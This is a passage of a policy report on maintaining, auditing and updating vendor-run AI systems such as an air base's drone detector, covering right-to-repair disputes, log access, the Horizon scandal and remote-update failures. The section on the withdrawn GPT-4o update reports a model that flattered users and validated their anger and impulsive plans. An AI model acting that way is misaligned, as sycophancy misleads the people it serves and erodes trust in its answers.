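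Negotiators removed the right-to-repair language from the final act after industry groups spent tens of millions of dollars lobbying against it, according to Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026). A statement accompanying the act, which Schwartz and colleagues quote, said the law was sufficient and blamed the Pentagon's planning, funding and management of data. The act did require the Pentagon to set up a system to track technical data and to review contracts for data it had failed to order, receive or keep.

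The dispute resumed in June 2026 with the bill for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment that would make government purpose rights the default for technical data and software delivered under future contracts. A company that wanted tighter restrictions would have to list each item and prove that it had paid for the development. The Senate committee's version would also let the military hire companies other than the original manufacturer for wartime repairs, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026).

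Roll Call also reports that General Bradford Gering, the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer, told senators that a control panel in an amphibious vehicle takes about eight months to repair through a contractor. He said a trained Marine with an original part could do the work in about four hours, and the whole process would take less than a month. Marines had also designed a $10 replacement for an antenna mast that could cost $5,644 from the manufacturer and take more than seven months to arrive.

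Warren and Sheehy (2026), the senators behind the Senate provision, collected similar statements from every service in a letter. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told them that dependence on a single manufacturer for some older aircraft parts had raised lifetime maintenance costs by an estimated 30 to 50 per cent. The senators chose which statements to include, and most came from officers answering their questions. The letter therefore shows that military leaders support a right to repair, but it is not an independent estimate of the savings.

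Industry's main objection concerns IP. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House committee, said that the amendment would make companies choose between protecting their IP and working with the Pentagon, and that those that stayed would charge more. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, called the earlier proposals "a solution in search of a problem" that would weaken the incentive to innovate. An opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2025) predicted that many small suppliers would stop competing for defence work if they had to hand over manuals and source code. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* warns that a law that went too far could drive away new firms, including drone and AI makers.

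Supporters reply that the government would pay for the data. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House committee, said that trade secrets would stay protected and that government auditors had looked for cases of the government compromising a contractor's IP and found none. Rowe and Kearby argue in *Trade Secrecy and the Government's Right To Repair* that the two sides could settle much of the dispute by using controlled disclosure methods that trade secret law already provides.

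Neither side can show how many companies would leave, because Congress has not passed such a law. The warning is more plausible for AI firms than for a company that makes only military vehicles, since an AI firm may have civilian customers and could lose more by revealing its model than it would gain from one defence contract.

Safety is also an argument for leaving repairs to the manufacturer. CSIS points out that if the government or a third party modifies a system, the Pentagon becomes responsible for its safety and reliability. The Pentagon would also need people who could keep software and digital data up to date. The services answer that waiting for a contractor also has dangers. Admiral Daryl Caudle, now the head of the Navy, told senators that it was "dangerous" for sailors to be unable to open a piece of equipment because that would void its warranty.

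For a replacement panel, the services probably have the stronger argument, since a trained technician can install the part and check that it works. It is harder to be sure that a retrained model works, so a customer that retrains its own should have enough test data to find any new errors.

Wider access also creates a security risk. Someone who stole a copy of the detector's model could test drones against it in private until they found one it missed. Keeping the model on the vendor's servers reduces the number of copies, but concentrates the risk in one place. *Protecting Innovation While Enabling Readiness*, from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), favours carefully limited access to data over broad mandates.

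Both sides claim the Army's support. Rogers said the Army had backed his narrower proposal, which would set up mediation for IP disputes, while supporters of the amendment said every service secretary who had appeared before the committee supported it. *Army launches 'night court' review of weapons systems* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Army has meanwhile begun reviewing its weapons to expand its own repair capability.

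Congress had not yet decided the matter in mid-November 2026. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that Rogers doubted the final act would include major changes. But Democrats have since won both chambers, and Adam Smith, who supported the amendment, is in line to replace Rogers as chair in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

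Even if the House amendment becomes law, it will apply only to future contracts, so it would not help the air base with its current contract. It would cover software the vendor delivers, but its effect on training data and a model that stays on the vendor's servers is less certain.

### Vendor technicians in combat zones

A military customer also has to consider whether the vendor's staff will be there when it needs them. In War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Lieutenant Colonel Steven Chetcuti warns that contractors can refuse to deploy to a dangerous area or leave when they wish. A commander also cannot order them to do anything outside their contract. If a technician's contract covers only the detector's sensors, for example, the commander can't reassign the technician to fix a failed network link.

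Many contractors have accepted the danger. Chetcuti cites estimates that 3,413 civilian contractors and 6,967 US service members died in America's wars after 2001. He gives no figures on how many contractors refused to go or left early. According to the opinion piece in Stars and Stripes, combat units need technology specialists to keep their systems working because the soldiers are there to fight.

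Chetcuti would keep most contractors away from the fighting and have a smaller group of specialised soldiers do the work at the front. Some of these soldiers could be reservists who do similar technical work in civilian life. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that contractors could qualify military staff to do certain repairs and guide them remotely, which would save travel and might keep warranties valid.

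Remote help suits AI because the engineers who retrain a model rarely need to visit. But the unit then depends on a network link, which an enemy may jam or destroy. Without the link, the base could not send recordings of a new drone or receive a corrected model, even with a vendor technician at the detector. The base could still replace hardware, change the alert threshold or reinstall an earlier version if it already had the necessary parts, permissions and files.

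### How long the air base goes without its detector

The air base's detector has one serious fault for every 180 days of running, on average. Its availability is the share of time that it is in working order:

Availability = average running time between faults ÷ (average running time between faults + average repair time)

If the vendor takes 30 days to repair each fault, availability is 180 ÷ 210, or 86 per cent. If the base can return to the previous version (rollback) in two days, availability is 180 ÷ 182, or 99 per cent.

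| How the base restores service | Days out of service per fault | Availability | Days without the detector per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rollback | 2 | 99% | 4 |
| Vendor repair | 30 | 86% | 52 |
| Vendor repair, then a 20-day local retest | 50 | 78% | 79 |
| Repair as slow as that of the Marines' panel | About 240 | 43% | 209 |

The third row is probably the most realistic for a retrained model. Rollback avoids most of the retesting delay because the base tested the earlier version when it first arrived.

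Rollback works only if the fault came with a recent update and the earlier version is still usable. It cannot fix a broken sensor, and it would not help with the new type of drone if the earlier version was not trained on it either. The earlier version may also have a security weakness that the update was meant to fix, or be incompatible with sensors the base has installed since. If the vendor keeps the only copy, the base cannot roll back locally.

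The base should report each fault to the vendor on the first day, before it knows whether rollback will work, so that a failed rollback doesn't delay the repair. If rollback fixed half of the faults in two days and the vendor took 30 days to fix each of the others, the average repair time would be 16 days and availability would be 92 per cent. If rollback fixed only a quarter, availability would be 89 per cent.

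The formula also counts the detector as working until someone notices a fault. Even if the base confirms every flight, it needs about 15 days to notice a fall to 85 per cent detection. Counting those days as lost time would lower availability to 80 per cent with a vendor repair and 91 per cent with rollback. This overstates the loss a little, because the detector still finds most drones during those days, but a fast repair is worth less if the base is slow to discover the fault.

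Suppose the commander needs the detector to be available 95 per cent of the time. Leaving aside the time it takes to notice a fault and retest a repair, the detector can be out of service for about 18 days a year. If the base relies on the vendor for every repair, the detector is out for 52 days, so the repair gap is 34 days a year. To close it, the base would have to cut the average repair time to about nine days, which it could do if rollback fixed three faults out of four.

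## Auditing a system the vendor built and runs

The air base's shift staff monitor the detector to decide whether to rely on it tonight. Auditors from outside the shift review the past months to check whether it worked as promised, whether operators followed their procedures, and whether anyone changed the system without permission. They depend on evidence that others have kept, so nobody could have audited what users did on the early NGC2 prototype, which kept no log of their actions.

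### What each level of access can establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify audits by how much the auditor can examine. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal calculations, and permission to retrain a copy. The paper uses "outside-the-box" for access to information about the system, such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor of the drone detector could use each kind of access differently:

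| Access | What the auditor could do | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Replay recorded flights and count the misses | The error rate of that version on those flights | Why it misses drones, and how it handles cases nobody tried |
| Internal | Search the model for inputs that fool it, and retrain a copy to see how its behaviour changes | Weaknesses that ordinary test cases would not reveal | What happened on a particular night last spring |
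| Documents and staff | Read logs, version histories and test results, and question engineers | What the vendor tested, what it knew, and who changed what | Whether the documents are accurate |

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a system's outputs, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and cannot see why a model fails. This argument is strongest for general-purpose models such as chatbots, whose users may ask for anything. A drone detector does one job, so a few hundred well-chosen test flights would cover a much larger share of the inputs that matter. For a base with few AI specialists, logs and version histories are probably more useful than model parameters that hardly anyone there could interpret.

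*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) also sets out four assurance levels, which range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A yearly visit to the air base would be near the bottom of this range.

Even an auditor who tests only outputs needs data that the vendor has not trained on. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), the Pentagon's manual on testing AI requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. The air base could easily break this rule by accident if it tests the system on recordings of missed drones that it has already sent the vendor for retraining. Good results on those recordings are weak evidence of how the system will perform on new flights. The base should therefore hold back some recordings of each type of drone for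 testing.

Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, also points out that each military service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force certified an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not have to accept or even read the Air Force's results. Some repeated testing is sensible because ships differ from aircraft, but without a shared standard of evidence, a small base cannot easily rely on an audit that someone else has paid for.

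### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu built and ran for the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent contractors, had to make up any shortfall that Horizon showed, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people faced prosecution and all but 50 to 60 were convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, which reports the first volume of the public inquiry's findings.

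In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. Subpostmasters had only limited reports and often could not find the cause of a shortfall. Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, though the Post Office had denied this for years. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

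Fujitsu kept an archive of branch transactions and released extracts on request. Its draft procedure, *Management of the Prosecution Support Service for Audit Record Queries* (2007), limited each request to one branch and at most 31 consecutive days. There was also a yearly limit on requests, and any above it had to wait until the following year. Only the Post Office's casework manager or a named deputy could make a request, so an accused subpostmaster could not go to Fujitsu directly.

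By 2024 the contract included 720 requests a year, according to the Post Office's *Letter from BSFf to Inquiry relating to process of making ARQ request* (2024). That was enough to cover 60 branches for a year. Each extra request cost £225, and Fujitsu usually took two to six weeks to answer. The Post Office could see the latest 12 months of data itself by then, but it still typically used more than its allowance, largely to assess subpostmasters' compensation claims. Fujitsu refunded the charges for extra requests made between July 2020 and December 2023, and has said it will not charge for requests related to the main compensation scheme.

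At that price, a full year of one branch's records would cost £2,700, far less than a criminal trial, so the limits alone do not explain what went wrong. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, and found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. In many of the cases, the Post Office had not obtained the archive data.

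Having the data did not settle everything either. Fujitsu's (2024) closing submissions on the prosecutions include a section headed "Failings in relation to ARQ data" ("ARQ data" is the inquiry's term for these extracts). Five of the inquiry's six volumes were still unpublished in July 2026, according to BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal*, so the inquiry has yet to give its final view of Fujitsu's responsibility.

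### What carries over from Horizon to AI

An AI vendor can also hold the evidence about its own system and limit how much of that evidence the customer sees. If the vendor can change the system remotely, the log has to record the actions of the vendor's engineers as well as the operators. Otherwise an auditor may blame an operator for a change that a vendor engineer made.

Horizon also shows that a customer's right to audit does not necessarily protect the customer's operators. The Post Office could request records, but it had reasons to believe Horizon, because doubting the system meant doubting its own accounts and prosecutions. If a drone gets past an air base's detector, the vendor and the commander may both find it convenient to blame the operator on duty, so that operator needs a way to get the shift's log. Fujitsu's *Audit Record Query (ARQ) Request Form*, introduced later, at least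 requires the Post Office to state whether it wants the data for action against a postmaster or to support a claim for redress.

The comparison between branch accounting software and a drone detector is weaker for finding faults. Branch accounts have a correct total, so a false shortfall was a defect, and engineers could look for its cause in the code. A drone detector will miss some drones even when it works as designed, so a single miss proves little, and auditors have to estimate an error rate from a sample. They may also be unable to reproduce a miss unless the vendor has kept the software version in use at the time.

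### Human oversight in the Pentagon's software rules

Auditors need a standard to judge a system against, and the buyer usually has to set it during planning. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines how well the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main set of rules for buying software, helps programme offices do this.

The researchers invented two programmes, because following real ones would have taken years and required access to internal documents. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. The other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the pathway's planning phase and listed the documents, decisions and reviews that the rules required. They included the flight planner to show whether a gap in the rules was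 specific to AI or affected all software.

They rated the rules on five concerns. "Explicit" meant the rules contained a direct instruction, "Partial" meant they covered the subject but left the programme office to work out important details, and "Absent" meant they contained no meaningful guidance. For the AI system, testing was Explicit and the other four were Partial: human oversight, data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, and management after delivery.

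Pentagon policy calls for accountability and for people to be able to override AI systems. But the pathway does not require a plan for human oversight, and no fixed review before development begins checks that people will be able to override the system. The ordinary rules were enough for the flight planner because its users could check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather.

The weakness in traceability may matter more to an auditor. The rules do not clearly require a record that links each release to its training data, model, software and settings. Lugo and Davis warn that without such a record, investigators might be unable to tell whether a bad targeting recommendation came from hacked code, corrupted data or a compromised model.

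The author, who has experience in defence acquisition, made all the ratings alone, and nobody repeated them independently. The study covers written rules for the planning phase and does not measure what programme offices do. A careful office could write its own oversight plan, while a careless one could overlook the AI-specific testing guidance because it is in supplementary documents. The results are good evidence of where the rules leave gaps, but not of how many programmes have poor oversight.

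### Staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Testing rules also need people to enforce them. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the military services' tests of major weapons and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. That was about half of the 94 people it had at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Measured by authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30, the cut was 76 per cent, which is why published accounts of it differ so much.

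The office had 45 positions by September 2025, according to a GAO audit reported in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so the cuts do not account for the whole fall. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster route for fielding new equipment.

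GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff at the independent testing office said they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know. The office also depended on a contractor to manage the database of test data, and when it stopped work on a support contract, staff had trouble getting that data for about two months. GAO has asked whether the Pentagon needs its own database.

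The effect on AI testing is harder to establish. The published findings include a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, not AI, and they include no example of a system that reached troops with a fault the office would have caught. But the same office issued the 2024 manual on testing AI, and DOT&E has said in its annual report that the department needs to recruit and keep AI specialists. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), describes the methods for testing AI as "still emerging" in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. Losing experienced testers probably does more damage when there is no established procedure to follow.

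Hegseth said that the office had redundant functions and that the changes would save $300 million a year. GAO found that the changes simplified some processes. The services still have their own test teams, but those teams belong to the organisations that want the new weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials said that Congress valued the office because its reports gave a second account of how programmes were going.

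By August 2026 the office had put those annual reports behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Staff at a US base could still log in, but a hospital or a foreign buyer interested in similar technology could no longer read the reports.

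The Pentagon has also struggled to staff the office that oversees its responsible use of AI. In February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten posts, and in April 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

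### Log-keeping law and contract clauses

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. These duties will take effect in 2027 and 2028, along with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems.

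If logs are kept for only six months, an agency that audits a system once a year could find that half of them are gone. If the vendor hosts the system, the agency may not control any logs. Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires providers to give regulators access to their logs on a reasoned request, but the Act gives deployers no equivalent right, so they need to put one in the contract. A military base needs to do the same because the Act does not cover it.

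A White House budget office memo of April 2025, M-25-22, gives US federal buyers a starting point. Lugo and Davis report that it supports contract terms for continued testing, independent evaluation and the use of test data that the agency controls. ARI also wants vendors to provide a "model card" before the government awards a contract. The card would list the tests the vendor has done, representative training data and known failure modes. Auditors could later compare the system's behaviour with the card.

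The air base could ask for these terms:

| Contract term | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| The auditor chooses the records, at random or for a stated reason | The vendor releases only records that make the system look good |
| The vendor keeps logs and old model versions for two years | A yearly audit arrives after the evidence has gone |
| Logs identify the model version and every remote action by the vendor's staff | Nobody can tell an operator's action from the vendor's |
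| The auditor may run test cases that the vendor has never seen | The vendor has trained the model on the test |
| The vendor answers within ten working days, with no limit on requests after an accident | An investigation has to wait for next year's allowance |
| Operators can obtain the records of their own shifts | An accused operator has no evidence |
| The same terms bind subcontractors | A cloud company holds the logs and has no duty to release them |

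### Vendors' reasons for limiting access

A vendor may fear that an auditor will learn its trade secrets and later work for a competitor. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could examine a model on the developer's premises, or run tests through an interface that returns the results without releasing the model's parameters. The vendor and the customer could also agree on an auditor they both trust, who would sign a confidentiality agreement.

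Security is also a good reason for caution, because a detailed audit report could help an intruder as much as a stolen copy of the model. The auditor could give the full list of weaknesses only to the base and the vendor, and publish the overall error rate. If the logs contain other customers' data, the vendor can keep a separate log for each customer.

Restricting access can also protect the evidence. Under Fujitsu's 2007 procedure, only named staff could use the Horizon archive, from dedicated workstations in a secure area, and one person was to handle each request from start to finish where possible. This makes it easier to show a court that nobody altered the records on their way there, but it also means that only the vendor's staff can testify to the state of the archive.

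A better arrangement would be for the system to send the base a copy of each log entry as it is created, with a cryptographic hash. The hash is a short code calculated from the entry, and it would no longer match if anyone changed the entry later. Automatic copying would also address the complaint that requests take up engineers' time. Auditors would still have to compare a sample of entries with camera footage, because neither the copy nor the hash would prove that an entry was accurate to begin with.

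### What 60 records can show

The air base's contract allows 60 log records a year. Suppose that an auditor picks them at random and looks for procedural errors, such as an alert that never reached the operator's screen or a setting that someone changed without approval. The auditor finds none. The highest error rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

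Here n is the number of records. For 60 records the limit is 4.9 per cent, so the audit rules out only an error rate above about 5 per cent. If one record in 100 contained an error, the auditor would still have a 55 per cent chance of finding none.

To rule out an error rate above 1 per cent, the auditor needs about 300 error-free records, which would take five years to obtain under the contract. The vendor would have replaced the model about 30 times by then, so the result would be an average over about 30 versions, nearly all of them no longer in use.

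| Records checked | Time under the contract | Upper limit if none has an error | Upper limit if one has an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 days (one version) | 26% | 39% |
| 60 | 1 year | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 120 | 2 years | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 300 | 5 years | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,040 | About 17 years | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The top row is the most worrying for a system that changes every 60 days, because ten clean records cannot rule out that a new version mishandles a quarter of its alerts.

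The formula works only if the auditor selects the records at random. Suppose instead that the vendor chose 60 records of confirmed drone flights and none showed a missed drone. The detector normally misses 5 per cent of drones, so a random sample of 60 would contain about three misses on average, and would contain none only about 5 per cent of the time. The auditor would therefore have good reason to ask how the vendor chose the records.

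An auditor may still want to pick some records deliberately, for example from the first days after an update or from cases where an operator overruled the detector, because errors are probably more common there. But the auditor cannot use those records to estimate the overall rate, and if they took up 20 of the 60, the limit from the other 40 would rise to 7.2 per cent.

If the commander wants to rule out an error rate above 1 per cent every year, the audit gap is about 240 records a year. Buying them one at a time would cost about £54,000 a year at the £225 that Fujitsu charged for an extra request. Ruling out that rate for every version would take about 1,800 records a year. The base has only 1,040 confirmed drone flights, so the auditor would have to include alerts caused by birds, which go through the same screens and procedures.

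## Accepting, delaying or refusing remote updates

The air base's vendor has a new version of the detector's model ready every 60 days. The base can install it at once, wait until it has done its own retest, or keep the current version. The US warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis faced the same choice, and apparently didn't know enough to make it confidently. Many customers don't get this choice because their updates are delivered in a way that lets the vendor decide the timing.

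### How an update arrives

The vendor often installs the update, usually over a network and sometimes by sending a technician. In other cases, the vendor publishes the new version, and the customer's staff download and install it when they are ready. On a closed network, which has no link to the internet, someone has to copy the files onto a disk, check them for malware and carry them in.

A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, and the customer's software sends it requests and receives answers through an interface. The vendor can replace the model, or the software around it, without changing the interface or sending anything to the customer's site.

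| Route | Who controls the timing | Earlier tests | Operator training | Audit records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor installs it | Vendor, unless the contract gives the customer a veto | Out of date from the moment of installation | Operators may discover the change on shift | The vendor has the exact time; the customer may not |
| Customer fetches it | Customer | Valid until the customer installs the update | Operators can train first | The customer's own staff record the change |
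| Someone carries it into a closed network | Customer | Valid for longer, though the version ages | Operators have plenty of time | The transfer leaves a clear date, but the vendor does not see local faults |
| Hosted model changes | Vendor | May lapse without the customer knowing | Nobody knows what to teach | Logs may show the same product name before and after |

A hospital that tested a hosted model in March may be using a different one in June under the same name, and its error statistics for the year would then mix the two. Software on a closed network never changes unexpectedly, but an urgent correction can take weeks to reach it.

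One product can use more than one route. For example, the base might decide when to install a new model, while the vendor can adjust the alert threshold remotely at any time.

### Car recalls and the CrowdStrike failure

The best argument for remote updates is that they reach nearly everyone. In an ordinary car recall, owners have to take the car to a workshop, and many never do. GAO reported in 2011 that American recalls since 2000 had, on average, led to repairs on about 65 per cent of the recalled cars. A remote update needs no workshop visit and can reach almost every connected car within weeks.

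A high installation rate doesn't prove that an update works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them an over-the-air update to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation four months later because updated cars had crashed. The regulator also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

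Remote updates can also deliver faults. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its software. The file made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many of them could not restart properly to receive the correction, so staff had to delete the file from each one by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

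CrowdStrike's customers could already choose to keep its main program one or two versions behind the latest. That choice did not cover the faulty file, which the company treated as threat-detection content and sent to everyone at once. It later promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over them. Because the crashes were immediate and obvious, even an hour's pause after the first small group would have spared most of the computers, but a slight decline in a model's performance would be harder to notice.

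### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

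The update passed OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints from users. OpenAI had not told them about the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

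### The faults in Claude

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models, not to new models. The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August.

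Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and released them to small groups first, but neither method revealed the decline. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so average scores hardly moved. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, after complaints had increased.

One of the three faults came from an attempted repair. Engineers removed a workaround added the previous December because they thought they had corrected the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to produce bad outputs.

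Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three changes to the product around the model. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

| System | What changed | From release to correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | New training signals | 5 days |
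| Claude, 2025 | Requests went to the wrong servers | 30 days until the correction, and 12 more to finish installing it on Anthropic's own platform |
| Claude, 2025 | A wrong server setting corrupted some text | 8 days |
| Claude, 2025 | New code for choosing words exposed a compiler bug | About 10 to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Claude Code, 2026 | The default level of reasoning fell from high to medium | 34 days |
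| Claude Code, 2026 | A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 15 days |
| Claude Code, 2026 | A new instruction told the model to write less | 4 days |

Users' complaints were important in alerting both companies to the problems. Anthropic first saw the effect of the instruction to write less, a 3 per cent drop, in a broader set of tests that it ran because users had complained about Claude Code.

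InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 files of Claude Code sessions and found that the tool had started editing code sooner and studying it less beforehand. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm all her claims. She could do this analysis because she had the session records, and the air base would not have equivalent records for its detector.

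Customers also learned the details late. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, recorded the company's public notice on 9 September, 35 days after the first fault began. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), only on 12 September.

The table relies on the companies' own accounts, and vendors that had similar faults may have published nothing, so it doesn't show how often updates go wrong. It probably understates how long a specialised system would stay faulty. ChatGPT and Claude have millions of users who can complain online within hours, while a vendor supplying 20 air bases has about 800 operator posts. Those operators also can't report that the detector missed a drone if nobody saw the drone.

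### Notice and version pinning

The customer first has to know that a change is coming. After the GPT-4o case, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The air base would need at least 20 days' notice before an update takes effect to finish its retest in time.

The notice should also cover changes outside the model, such as a new alert threshold or different servers. A vendor can't warn customers about every adjustment without sending too many messages, so a workable contract might require advance notice of anything likely to alter the outputs and a searchable record of everything else. Anthropic's change of 29 August would probably have been in the record, since its engineers considered it routine, but customers could at least have compared the date with their own error counts.

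Version pinning keeps a system on one version until the customer chooses to change it. Vendors of hosted models often let customers request a version by date, although they eventually withdraw old ones. The CrowdStrike and Claude cases show that a pin can cover too little. CrowdStrike's customers could delay updates to the program but not to the content file, and a customer who kept using Claude Sonnet 4 throughout August 2025 could still have had requests sent to the wrong server. The air base should therefore pin the model, its settings and the software that runs it together.

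The base can check that the pinned version has not changed by running the same 100 recordings through the detector every night. A fixed model with fixed settings should give practically identical outputs, so a change in several of them would suggest that someone had altered the system. Chatbots vary their wording from one answer to the next, so a customer checking one would have to repeat each question and compare averages.

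A nightly check is poor at catching rare faults. If 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong server at random, a check of 100 requests would include a misrouted one only 55 per cent of the time, and the answer to that request might look normal.

Pinning a version also preserves its known faults and security weaknesses, and its performance can decline as local conditions change. The vendor may charge more to support several versions, because its engineers have to test every correction on each one.

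### Local retests and staged release

In a local retest, the base replays the same recordings through the old and new versions. The comparison has to cover individual misses as well as overall detection rates. Suppose each version misses 10 of 200 recorded drones, a detection rate of 95 per cent, but only two of the misses are the same. The new version has corrected eight errors and introduced eight others. Operators who had learned the old version's weaknesses would know about only two of the new version's ten misses.

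The base should therefore look at the 16 recordings on which the versions disagree. An even split suggests that neither version is better overall. If the new version had done worse on 12 of the 16, it would have missed 14 drones, or 7 per cent, and the old one only six. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that unfavourable to the new one would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The base should also check whether the new errors have something in common, because eight misses of the same drone matter more than eight unrelated ones.

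Staged release limits how many customers a bad version can reach. The vendor sends the update to a small group, waits for results, and continues only if they are good. If the vendor started with two of its 20 bases, those two would confirm about 40 flights a week, enough to detect a fall from 95 to 85 per cent in roughly eight days. The other 18 bases would keep their existing version during that time.

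Trying an update on a small group first depends on measuring the right thing. OpenAI did this with its update but measured whether people liked it, and people may well like flattery. Anthropic's first trial groups did not reveal its faults either. After the 2026 problems, Anthropic promised longer tr periods and more gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

Some base has to be the first to install an update. It should not be one that expects an attack, and it could reasonably ask for a lower price or extra support from the vendor's staff.

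### Rollback and retraining

Even with a usable copy of the earlier version, rollback can be slow. OpenAI's took a day because the company wanted to avoid new problems while moving so many users. CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its file stopped further damage but could not fix computers that had already crashed. The base should practise rollback on a quiet day and time it, because the two days it is counting on are otherwise a guess.

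Operators' training has to match the version of the model in use. They already spend five days training on each update, and the 16 recordings on which the versions disagreed would be good training material. After a rollback, they need a reminder of the old version's weaknesses, or they will watch for errors the detector no longer makes and miss the ones it has started making again.

### Three sets of rules

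Regulators and buyers have handled remote updates very differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get approval for changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that other changes may still need a new application.

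FDA Law Blog (2025) lists further details that belong in the plan, including whether the update is automatic, when it will happen, how many devices in use will receive it, and what users have to do. FDA guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose a different approach. The plan is an arrangement between the manufacturer and the regulator, and a hospital has no automatic part in it.

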